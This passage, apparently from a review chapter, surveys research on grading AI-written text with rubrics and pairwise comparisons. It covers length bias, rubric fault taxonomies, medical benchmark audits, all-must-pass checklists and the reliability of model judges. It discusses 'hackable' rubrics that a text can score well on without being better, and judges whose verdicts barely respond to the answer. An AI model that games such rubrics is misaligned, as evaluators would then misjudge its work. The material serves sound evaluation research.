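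Length is a serious problem here. The "excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones, and the higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs. A program that always chose the longer answer would therefore have had a higher win rate than every lawyer and model in the study.

Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment. They kept the "excellent" answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one at the same quality setting, making it longer than the "excellent" answer by as many words as it had been shorter. If the "excellent" answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the rewrite would have about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers then made 300 comparisons using pairs they had judged before. They preferred the "excellent" answer 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent before the rewrite.

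A simple model divides the original advantage into a part that depends on which answer is longer, L, and a remainder, Q:

Before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

After: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about two thirds of the advantage was associated with length. If the answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have preferred the "excellent" one about 57 percent of the time. That is close to the rubrics' win rate of 54 percent, although the two figures cover different pairs and only the 57 percent figure adjusts for length.

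The lawyers may have had good reasons to prefer longer answers, which can contain more useful analysis. Lengthening the weaker answers may also have improved them. But the experiment makes it hard to attribute most of the original result to experts recognizing subtle qualities.

The results by experience also suggest that tacit expertise was not the main explanation. If it were, the most senior lawyers should have recovered the intended order best. In comparisons, lawyers with at least 20 years' experience had a win rate of 0.557, while those with four to seven years had 0.743. Yang and colleagues say the advantage of comparison over rubrics was more consistent among highly experienced lawyers, but they caution against reading too much into differences by experience. Senior lawyers may have had a different idea of quality from the one in the prompt.

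The study also tried only one set of rubrics, and Yang and colleagues accept that another set might have done better. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) adds that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. Nagl also objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. Yang and colleagues partly tested this by generating answers with mixed settings, such as high precision and low completeness. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparison, winning at a rate of 0.58 against 0.45 with rubrics, but no lawyers judged these answers.

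JudgmentBench is therefore good evidence that an expert-written rubric can fail to separate answers that readers tell apart, but weaker evidence that the readers were responding to quality.

### What a preference leaves out

A pairwise result doesn't show which facts are missing or wrong. If a judge prefers one biography of Halvorsen to another, both may still omit the herbarium and give the wrong year of death. A writer can't use the result to correct either text, and a reader can't tell from it whether the preferred one is good enough. Yang and colleagues recommend comparison as the default for evaluating legal AI, and rubrics where evaluators need to know why one answer is better than another.

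The objection matters most for exams. Nagl points out that German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, and a bare preference for one script over another doesn't provide them. A result based on comparisons also depends on who else took the exam, so the same script could pass one year and fail the next. Nagl concludes that pairwise comparison currently suits leaderboards better than exams.

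The time saving also shrinks as the number of texts grows. Three texts make three pairs, so both methods in JudgmentBench required three judgements, but ten texts make 45 pairs. At the study's median times, comparing all 45 would take about 86 minutes, while scoring each text once would take 47. Evaluators can reduce the time by comparing only some of the pairs, but this makes the ranking less certain.

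Language models have their own biases when they compare texts. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several, including preferences for texts in a particular position in the prompt, longer texts, and texts the judge wrote itself. Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because an evaluator can run each comparison in both orders. Length bias is harder, because a longer text may deserve to win. Scoring each text separately removes the effect of order but not the other two biases.

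An evaluator can also ask the judge to compare texts using a rubric. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had language models grade American law school exams. According to Nagl's review, the study covered 205 student scripts from four exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. GPT-5 did no better when it compared scripts in pairs using the same rubric than when it scored them one at a time.

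On these exams, the judge's information about the professor's standards mattered more than whether it compared answers or scored them. But the study measured success by the professor's grades, which favours a judge that has the professor's rubric. JudgmentBench measured success by a quality label in a prompt, which favours a judge that responds to an answer's overall impression. Neither study had an independent measure of quality, so they don't settle which method is better.

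Evaluators who want reasons as well as a ranking can ask which text a judge prefers on each criterion, as Wang and colleagues do when they compare AI-written articles with Wikipedia's. Nagl notes that nobody has yet tested a version for legal exams that compares each script with fixed examples and gives a reason for every criterion.

### AI-written sections of research papers

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta found that model judges often prefer AI-written text to an expert's. They removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from a published computer science paper. A model wrote a replacement of similar length from the rest of the paper, and a judge compared it with the original. They first reported the result in a September 2026 blog post, described in Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), and published the full account in October.

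Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Length and position are unlikely to explain this preference, because the sections were similar in length and the judges saw each pair in both orders.

The preference for the AI-written section was stronger with a rubric. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each missing section, and the AI-written section scored higher under these rubrics every time. The early rubrics they examined were mostly long lists of claims, methods and results from the paper. A model could do well by summarizing the whole paper in one section, while the human author lost points for deliberately leaving details out. A biographer who leaves out the name of Halvorsen's ship could lose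 points in the same way if the rubric lists it.

Li and colleagues treat the preference for AI text as a mistake because they assume the published section is better. That is plausible for the work of good researchers, but it isn't true of every kind of writing. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI-written reviews of journal articles beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) reports that former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases, without knowing which ones they were.

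Law professors showed a similar preference in a Stanford study. Sixteen of them answered 40 questions about contract law and then judged answers blind. AI answers won 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*. The professors marked 3.5 percent of the AI answers and 12 percent of the human ones as potentially misleading or harmful.

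In other cases people and model judges disagree sharply. *on slop 1* describes a small blind test in which the person running it preferred human-written text to a model's rewrites 90 percent of the time, while the model judge preferred the human text 5 percent of the time. The test reflects only one person's taste, but it shows why a model judge's preferences need checking against people's on the same kind of text.

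To correct the preference, Li and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for generating rubrics so that human sections would score higher than AI ones. They used 52 sections from 13 papers and held out five of the papers for testing. On those five, the average score for human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the average for AI sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose. Supporters of comparison might expect these qualities to be hard to list, but the result suggests that rubrics can capture at least some of them.

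The rubrics were revised to produce higher human scores, so those scores do not prove that the new rubrics measure quality. Li and colleagues then trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to score well on the rubrics. In blind tests on sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained version to the untrained one 16 times to 2. This check is more independent, but it is small and doesn't compare the model's writing with the human originals.

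The method helped much less with encyclopaedia writing. On a scale where human-written Wikipedia sections score 10, training raised the model's score from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training. Li and colleagues suggest that the judge they used in training was too weak to recognise good writing in this format.

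## Whether sound criteria can be written in advance

A rubric's author usually decides what a good answer must contain before reading any answers. Supporters think a careful author can do this because the task implies most of the requirements. Someone who asks for a short biography of a botanist presumably wants to know what she discovered, whoever writes it. Critics reply that even careful authors leave out requirements that matter, which lets bad texts pass, and add others that don't, which makes good texts fail.

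The dispute is older than language models. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, criticises the common university practice of judging essays, reports and creative work against fixed criteria and combining the results with a formula. Sadler argues that even if markers made no mistakes, this would often produce a different grade from judging the work as a whole, because a fixed list can miss qualities that a skilled reader would notice.

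Sadler makes an exception for some technical tasks. If students have to design a method for solving a type of problem, the criteria might be whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it copes with difficult cases. If nothing else matters, a method that does well on all three is a good method. Long factual texts seem to fall in between. It is easy to specify a person's year of death in advance, but much harder to specify what makes a good explanation of why a discovery mattered.

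People change their criteria once they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). Participants in their study added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. For example, two participants first wanted every item the model extracted to be a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most were. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) lists several tools for checking AI grading that still require users to state their criteria first.

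Writing criteria after seeing the answers also has risks. If a grader relaxes a criterion because the model keeps failing it, the standard starts to depend on the model. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay users wrote criteria both before and after seeing outputs. Some themes were less common in the later criteria, possibly because the outputs narrowed people's attention. For example, a pharmacist who reads ten fluent information sheets that omit kidney disease might forget to include it in the criteria.

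### Eight ways a rubric can fail

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sort the faults of rubrics into eight types. Three experts critiqued 85 rubrics from five collections, which covered tasks such as coding, creative writing and research reports. They revised the list of faults over four rounds, until they found nothing new to add.

The examples below come from invented rubrics for the request "Write a one-page biography of Ines Halvorsen that covers her scientific work."

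| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The criterion depends on taste and gives the judge no guidance | "The biography is engaging" |
| Non-atomic | One criterion joins several requirements, with no partial credit | "States her birthplace, university and year of death" |
| Ungrounded | The judge has to check a fact without an answer or a way to find it | "All dates are correct" |
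| Misaligned or rigid | The criterion demands something the request doesn't, or accepts only one of several good approaches | "Has exactly five paragraphs" |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the request requires | Nothing in the rubric concerns her scientific work |
| Hackable | A text can score highly without being any better | One point for every place name |
| Low signal | Good and bad texts get similar scores | Every criterion is like "is about Halvorsen" |
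| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | "Says where she was born" and "Names her birthplace" |

Some of these flaws are easy to confuse. If a rubric has nothing about Halvorsen's education, a criterion is missing. The criterion "covers her education well" is subjective, and "names the correct university" is ungrounded if it doesn't say which university that is. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of how such flaws affect scores. One rubric omits an essential criterion, so a factual error goes unnoticed, and another has criteria so loose that a wrong answer passes.

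People can identify these faults fairly consistently. Pairs of experts agreed 87 percent of the time on whether a rubric had a given fault, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. When Qi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find the same faults, its performance varied widely by fault, with an F1 of 0.86 for subjective criteria but 0 for hackable rubrics.

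Qi and colleagues found missing criteria in 47 percent of the human-written rubrics and 37 percent of the model-written ones. They found misaligned or rigid criteria in 63 percent of the human-written rubrics and 20 percent of the model-written ones. Model-written rubrics were more often subjective (87 percent, compared with 53) and non-atomic (60 percent, compared with 26). The two groups came from different collections and covered different tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the task.

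It is also unclear how much these faults matter in practice. In two of the collections, rubrics that led a judge to disagree with people about which answer was better averaged 3.66 faults, compared with 3.15 for the others. The correlation was 0.16, so the number of faults only weakly predicts whether a rubric will give the wrong result.

### An audit of medical rubrics

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied RIFT's list of faults to HealthBench Professional, whose criteria physicians wrote for individual cases. They used GPT-5.4 to examine each of the 1,135 criteria separately, and then each conversation's rubric as a whole. They repeated this with four other models.

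| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% of criteria | 55.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% of criteria | 16.4% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% of criteria | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% of criteria | 20.6% |
| Missing criteria | 97.7% of conversations | 89.1% |

The models mostly disagreed with each other, which makes these rates less alarming. The share of non-atomic criteria ranged from 11.4 to 29.6 percent depending on the model, and the share of low-signal rubrics from 12.4 to 89.7 percent. The average kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.08 to 0.30 across the faults, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 when models judged whether an answer met a criterion. Models seem to find it much harder to agree on whether a criterion is good than on whether an answer meets it.

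No physician checked the flags, so some may reflect the models' misunderstandings. A model might flag a criterion as "misaligned" because the user never asked for the information, when the physician included it because users don't know to ask. The figure for missing criteria is more plausible because HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per conversation, which can hardly cover everything a clinician might need. But a model that looks for omissions in a short list will nearly always find one, so the figure doesn't show how many omissions are serious.

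### Bundled criteria and partial credit

Dixit and Hosseini tested one fault more directly. They split each criterion that used the phrase "at least one of the following" or "all of the following" into separate criteria and divided its points equally among them. The same judge then regraded the same answers, so only the rubric had changed.

Suppose a rubric has a bundled 6-point criterion covering Halvorsen's moss genus, her herbarium and her expedition to Patagonia, and a bundled penalty covering three errors, one of which is a wrong year of death. The biography in the earlier example mentions only the expedition and gives the wrong year of death.

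| Bundled criterion | What the biography does | Points when bundled | Points when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions at least one of the three | Mentions one | 6 | 2 |
| Mentions all three | Mentions one | 0 | 2 |
| Makes at least one of three errors | Makes one | −6 | −2 |

Splitting an "at least one" criterion should lower scores, and splitting an "all of" criterion should raise them. For penalties, the effects should be reversed. These opposite predictions make the test more convincing, because a judge that had only become stricter would lower both kinds of score.

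As predicted, splitting the criteria lowered the average score by 8 to 16 percentage points in conversations with an "at least one" criterion, depending on the model that answered and the judge. It raised the average by 19 points in conversations with an "all of" criterion. The drop occurred partly because answers often satisfied only one of the options, which was enough to meet the original criterion. This happened for 52 of the 219 "at least one" criteria that Dixit and Hosseini could split.

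The effect on the whole test was much smaller, because most conversations had no bundled criteria and the two kinds partly cancelled out. Dixit and Hosseini compared six models using two judges. Splitting every bundle lowered the models' scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points with one judge and 0.6 to 2.2 with the other, but their ranking stayed the same. When they added a seventh model on a smaller set of conversations, two models that had been 0.3 points apart changed places under one judge.

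They repeated the test on two other medical benchmarks. On LiveMedBench, splitting one kind of bundle at a time changed average scores by less than a point. On MentalHealthBench, splitting raised most scores slightly instead of lowering them. This follows from the arithmetic, because 53 percent of the "at least one" criteria there are penalties, compared with 11 percent on HealthBench Professional. The rankings again stayed the same.

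Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing bundled requirements as separate criteria. This is good advice for "all of" criteria if a partial answer has some value. It is less convincing for "at least one" criteria, because the criterion's author may want only one item. For example, a patient who needs one safe painkiller doesn't need three. GAMUT uses open-ended lists for such questions. Dixit and Hosseini accept that their results don't show which way of scoring is right, and that clinicians would have to decide.

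Some bundling is probably acceptable when an evaluator only wants to rank models. It matters more when the evaluator has set a pass mark of 50 percent, because a change of two or three points could decide whether a model passes.

### Criteria written by people and by models

The best evidence for writing criteria in advance comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,147 pairs of answers to requests such as coding, science and everyday questions, with people's judgements of which answer was better. Annotators wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing either answer. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer combined their lists and removed anything subjective or unnecessary.

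Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to choose the better answer either without a rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself, or with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

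Some judges did worse than chance (50%) because Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for misleading pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary answers. But within each row only the rubric changed, and judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with the human rubric than with the model's own.

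The team tried some of the human-written rubrics on other model-written answers before finalising them, so they did not write every criterion entirely in advance. Human-written rubrics can also work poorly. In JudgmentBench, expert rubrics barely separated answers of different intended quality.

Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with human ones. Five generation methods recovered only 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria, and 54 to 76 percent of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. They call the second figure a "hallucination rate", which is a little harsh, since a criterion can be reasonable even if the human author didn't think of it.

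A bad rubric can reverse a verdict. In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts every SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human-written rubric requires the answer to admit that this is unrealistic and to say which queries the code supports. The model-written rubric is written as if the task were possible and requires particular software libraries. Under the model's rubric, an answer that admits it covers only some queries fails, while one that wrongly claims to handle them all passes.

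Generating more criteria didn't help much. GPT-4o mini's accuracy went from 48.0 percent with four sampled rubrics to 46.8 percent with 32. Adding more human criteria raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4 percent with two to 85.3 percent with eight. Even two human criteria worked much better than Gemini's own complete rubric, which gave 58.0 percent.

A model may write better criteria if it can imitate experts. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) asked a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, to write criteria for questions from HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. When the model worked alone, its criteria matched the human ones poorly. When it first read human-written rubrics for similar questions, its criteria were closer to the human ones and better at separating good answers from bad ones. This reduces the experts' work but does not eliminate it, because somebody still has to write the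 rubrics that the model reads.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, suggest that models can generate the right criteria but have trouble selecting them. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write criteria for reviews of legal and business documents. The model went through the documents in several ways, such as checking each clause of a contract or tracing a company's name across documents. On four test tasks, the resulting pool covered 87.6 percent of the experts' criteria. When a program tried to choose the best 60 from the pool without seeing the experts' list, its selection covered only 34.9 percent.

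The pool contained enough good criteria for a short list. When Karkehabadi and colleagues used the experts' rubric to guide the choice, 60 criteria reached the full 87.6 percent. Their program chose criteria that closely resembled others in the pool, which favours whatever the model repeats most often. An important but unusual requirement would rank low, so a better selection method might close much of the gap. The test is also small, and the researchers used the same model to write the criteria and to judge whether they matched the experts'.

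### When every criterion must pass

An unnecessary criterion does limited damage when the grade is a weighted sum, but much more when a text has to meet every criterion. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, October 2026) studied the rule that every criterion must be met.

The main experiment used 12 fictional company computer systems, each with two security problems and several minor issues that a report could mention or leave out. The researchers prepared 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. A flawed report might miss a problem, invent one, put it in the wrong place or exaggerate its effects. The judge, a Claude model, had a full description of each system and answered yes or no to every criterion.

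One of the researchers wrote six criteria for each system, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve. Every flawed report failed both sets, but 96 to 98 percent of the correct reports passed the hand-written criteria and only 2 to 8 percent passed the generated ones.

Results were similar with three Claude models as judges, and when the criteria were presented as a paragraph or each scored from 1 to 5. Correct reports failed some criteria, and nearly all of those criteria required something outside the task, such as advice on how to fix a problem. A rubric for Halvorsen's biography would have the same flaw if it required suggestions for further reading.

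The researcher knew exactly which problems the reports had to contain and what would earn a good label, while Opus was given only a description of the system and general instructions. The result is good evidence that a few unnecessary demands can ruin a rubric, but because of this difference it is weaker evidence that people write better criteria than models with the same information.

Removing the rubric wasn't a good solution. When the judges decided for themselves whether a report was correct, they passed every correct report, but also 75 to 100 percent of the reports that had missed a problem, because they had no criteria requiring them to check for completeness.

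A rubric can be too strict even if each criterion looks reasonable, because small error rates add up when a text must pass every criterion. If each of ten criteria wrongly fails 5 percent of correct texts and the mistakes are independent, only about 60 percent of correct texts pass. Asgari and colleagues found that multiplying the pass rates of the individual criteria predicted the actual results to within two percentage points across 12 versions of their rubrics.

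A more forgiving rule would pass texts that fail at most one criterion. In the same example, about 91 percent of correct texts would then pass. When Asgari and colleagues applied this rule to another set of generated criteria, with about eight per system, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6 to 69.4 percent, because nearly two thirds of the correct reports had failed exactly one criterion. But a text with a serious error may also fail only one criterion, so a biography whose only mistake is the year of death would pass.

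Evaluators can easily overlook this strictness if they test a rubric mainly on flawed texts. The same generated criteria caught 98.6 percent of flawed reports, so they would be 89 percent accurate on a test set in which nine out of ten reports were flawed. On a set split evenly between correct and flawed reports, they would be 52 percent accurate, about the same as guessing. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting separately how many correct texts pass and how many flawed ones fail.

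A repeat of the experiment used two human-labelled datasets. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, and RAGTruth contains answers and summaries that models wrote from supplied documents. Opus wrote ten general criteria for each dataset.

| Dataset and method | Correct texts passed | Flawed texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| SummEdits, no criteria | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| SummEdits, ten criteria | 76.7% | 83.6% |
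| RAGTruth, no criteria | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| RAGTruth, ten criteria | 41.2% | 95.0% |

The effect on RAGTruth is smaller than in the synthetic test but still large. One criterion there prohibited any conclusion the source didn't directly support, and more than half of the question-answering responses that people had accepted as faithful failed it. Answering a question from several passages usually takes a little inference. When the judge read the same ten criteria as a single paragraph and gave one overall verdict, 75 percent of the faithful texts passed. This somewhat supports Sadler's case for judging work as a whole, because the judge no longer rejected a good answer over one doubtful point.

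### What happens when a model revises a rubric

Many evaluators ask a model to review a rubric for gaps and unclear wording. Asgari and colleagues tested this practice by having Claude models revise criteria repeatedly without seeing any examples of correct grading. The table gives the results when Opus was free to make any change.

| Starting rubric | Data | What they measured | Before | After |
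|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Synthetic | Correct reports passed | 97% | 6–11% |
| Revised using labelled examples | Synthetic | Unforeseen omissions caught | 100% | 8–25% |
| Revised using labelled examples | SummEdits, human labels | Correct summaries passed | 78% | 59% |
| Revised using labelled examples | RAGTruth, human labels | Correct answers passed | 71% | 48% |

Opus made the hand-written rubric too strict by adding requirements such as advice on fixing the problems. The original criteria had caught none of the omissions that their author hadn't foreseen. One revised version caught 92 percent of them but also failed nearly every correct report.

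In the second row, the starting rubric had a criterion for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. A criterion like this can catch an omission that nobody predicted if the judge has a reliable source to compare the text with. Opus deleted it in nearly every case, once describing it as "the vague completeness check". Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced it with a fixed list of expected items. In several cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 kept the criterion but wrote the supposed answer into it. Each of the revised rubrics caught fewer of the unforeseen omissions.

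To find out which criteria were useful, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Under the all-must-pass rule, if a text fails k criteria, each of them gets 1/k of the responsibility, which counts as credit if the text is flawed and as blame if it is correct. A criterion has a "unique catch" if it is the only one that a flawed text fails.

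Here is an invented example with four criteria:

| Biography | Is it really correct? | Criteria it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the herbarium | No | "Mentions the herbarium" | 1 credit and a unique catch |
| Gives the wrong year of death | No | "Died in 1943" and "Dates match the archive" | Half a credit each |
| Has no errors or omissions | Yes | "Suggests further reading" | 1 blame |

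Without the herbarium criterion, a flawed biography would pass. Either of the two criteria about dates could be deleted without changing the results, but deleting both would change them. Deleting the criterion about further reading would only improve the checklist.

The Claude models tended to delete the wrong criteria. Over the 12 series of revisions on synthetic data, they removed 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had caught something that no other criterion caught, and only two had ever helped to fail a correct report.

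Asking the model to write its own tests didn't reveal that the generated rubric required unnecessary advice. In a separate attempt to repair the rubric, a model wrote sample reports with the verdicts they should receive, and revised the rubric when the judge disagreed. The verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of the 72 sample reports in every round, yet only 5.6 percent of the real correct reports passed at the end. The model had included the same unnecessary advice in its sample reports, so they met the rubric's requirements.

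### Labelled examples and limits on revision

A small number of labelled examples worked much better. Asgari and colleagues gave Opus 36 synthetic reports labelled only "pass" or "fail", together with the judge's answers under the existing criteria. One revision raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6 percent to more than 80 percent, without increasing the number of flawed reports that passed. Opus could now infer that advice was optional, because reports without it were labelled "pass".

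The same method helped on RAGTruth, which people had labelled. The share of faithful texts that passed rose from 42.9 to 71.4 percent, while the share of flawed texts caught fell by less than two percentage points. When Opus then reviewed this rubric without labels, it restored much of the original strictness. For instance, it again failed texts for misquoting minor details, which the labelled examples had shown to be acceptable.

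Restricting what the model could change partly solved the problem. When Opus could only delete or merge criteria, the rubrics for synthetic reports became shorter without getting worse. On SummEdits, however, the share of correct summaries that passed fell from 78 to 71 percent, because merging produced longer criteria that each required more.

Asgari and colleagues also tried four "gates", which are rules for accepting or rejecting a proposed revision:

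- The regression gate rejects a whole revision if it makes results noticeably worse on a set of labelled texts.
- The provenance gate protects criteria that came from a person or from labelled examples, and blocks new criteria that fail more than half of all texts.
- The Shapley gate prevents the deletion of any criterion with a unique catch and blocks new ones that fail a correct text.
- The combined gate applies both the provenance and Shapley rules.

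The regression gate missed damage that didn't appear in its labelled set. It accepted one revision that changed no verdicts in that set but cut the pass rate for correct reports outside it from 96 to 71 percent. The Shapley gate failed to protect the criterion about unforeseen omissions. Each system had only one labelled example of such an omission, and the test held back that example's label, so the criterion appeared useless.

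The combined gate was the most reliable on synthetic data, where it kept nine of the ten rubrics it was needed for within five points of their starting quality. It also prevented the damage on RAGTruth. On SummEdits it recovered only about half of the loss, partly because some of the rubric's learned content was in single clauses and the gate protected only whole criteria.

The gates mostly preserved good rubrics instead of improving them. An evaluator could get much the same result by not letting a model revise the rubric. The Shapley gate produced one clear improvement, on a RAGTruth rubric with a fixed number of criteria. The share of faithful texts that passed rose from 71 to 86 percent, and the share of flawed texts caught rose from 89 to 93 percent.

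All the judges and revisers in these experiments were Claude models, and other models might add different unnecessary requirements. The synthetic tests had at most 36 correct reports, and the tests used short reports, summaries and answers rather than full biographies or encyclopaedia articles. Longer texts can contain more unforeseen errors and omissions, which probably makes labelled examples more useful, but they also take more work to produce.

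Asgari and colleagues recommend having at least two labelled examples of every rare flaw. A checklist's author can invent examples before any real ones exist, but only of flaws they think of. Finding the others requires reading what the models write.

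## Whether the judge applies each criterion as written

A good criterion helps only if the judge's verdict depends on what the text says. If the criterion is "states that Halvorsen died in 1943", the judge should answer "not met" for a biography that says 1934, and "met" once the date is corrected. Evaluators can test this by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's, or by changing the text and checking whether the verdict changes too.

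### How often physicians disagree

No judge can agree perfectly with human graders who disagree with each other, as HealthBench's physicians did on more than a fifth of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* examines why the physicians disagreed.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained very little of their disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion mattered slightly more, but explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 30 percent of cases about asking the user for more context, 26 percent of those about emergency referrals and 19 percent of those about expressing uncertainty. Most of the variation depended on the particular conversation and reply.

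The odds that physicians disagreed more than doubled when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked important information. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This may be because physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and check whether the reply says so, but may picture different patients if the user never gives the patient's age. Missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

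HealthBench's judge agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates between 55 and 75 percent. A judge that often disagrees with a physician may therefore be as reliable as a second physician. People agree more often on plain facts, such as the claims in FActScore's biographies.

### Accuracy by type of criterion

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested judges on 3,486 single verdicts. For each, the judge read an instruction, a model's response and one criterion, and decided whether the response met the criterion.

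To find difficult cases, Pan and colleagues first had four models check all of a response's criteria in one call, then discarded the cases on which all four agreed. The models checked the remaining criteria again one at a time, and the cases on which they now agreed became the "easy" set. Two more models read the four models' reasons on the other cases, and those on which both reached the same verdict became the "hard" set.

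The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the response meets and on those it fails, so guessing would score 50 percent. On the easy set, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 65 percent, and the two best judges scored about 90. On the hard set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 56 percent, GPT-5.1 scored 72 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 85 percent, but it was one of the two models used to determine the correct answers for that set.

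These figures understate how well judges do on ordinary criteria, because even the "easy" cases initially caused disagreement. The answer key also contains mistakes. When people checked 160 of its verdicts, they agreed with 85 percent, so a judge that scores 85 percent on the hard set may be close to the highest score the test can measure.

The next table shows the simple accuracy of four judges on different types of criterion.

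| The criterion concerns | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Including certain content | 77.1% | 86.8% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Leaving out certain content | 80.4% | 87.8% | 71.4% | 83.9% |
| Staying on topic | 72.9% | 83.5% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| Format and structure | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| Order | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |
| General quality | 74.8% | 83.2% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
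| Keeping to a role | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| All types | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

Three of the four judges did slightly worse on format than they did overall, while o3-mini did better, so the evidence is mixed for Pan and colleagues' claim that format is difficult for all four. Order was a problem only for GPT-4o. Plain code can check much of format and order, but it is less useful for topic, quality and role, where the criteria are hard to judge because they are vague.

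### When the answer changes but the verdict doesn't

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026), Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether judges respond to the text at all. They had Qwen2.5-7B grade answers using the rubrics from HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, then trained classifiers to predict its verdicts from the wording of the criterion alone. In one set of tests on HealthBench, the classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88 percent.

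This could happen even with a perfect judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Nearly every biography of Halvorsen will meet "is about Halvorsen", but few will meet "names the ship that took her to Patagonia". Someone could predict most of those verdicts without reading the biographies.

Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report a second test that avoids it. They took 500 HealthBench conversations with one criterion each. For each conversation, they had another small model, Mistral-7B, write one reply that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge should have answered "met" for the first and "not met" for the second. It gave both correct answers for 37.7 percent of the 493 usable pairs.

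| The judge's verdicts on the two replies | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 37.7% |
| "Met" for both | 21.7% |
| "Not met" for both | 22.7% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% |

A judge that flipped a coin would get both right 25 percent of the time, so this judge did only a little better than chance. If the replies were as intended, about 60 percent of its individual verdicts were correct (37.7 percent plus half the sum of the two middle rows), close to the 65 percent the same model scored on Pan and colleagues' easy set.

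If a judge's errors are independent, 90 percent accuracy on single verdicts means it gets both verdicts right 81 percent of the time, while 65 percent accuracy means it gets both right only 42 percent of the time. A judge this weak would therefore score roughly this low even without any special tendency to ignore the answer. Bagaria and colleagues write that the findings don't reflect a limit of model capacity, but they tested only one judge.

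They also kept the reply fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in only 17 percent of cases for replies by Gemma and 32 percent for replies by Llama. In most of the other cases, the judge answered "not met" to both versions. Some of those answers may be correct, because a reply can fail both versions. For example, a reply that never mentions ibuprofen fails both "recommends ibuprofen" and "advises against ibuprofen".

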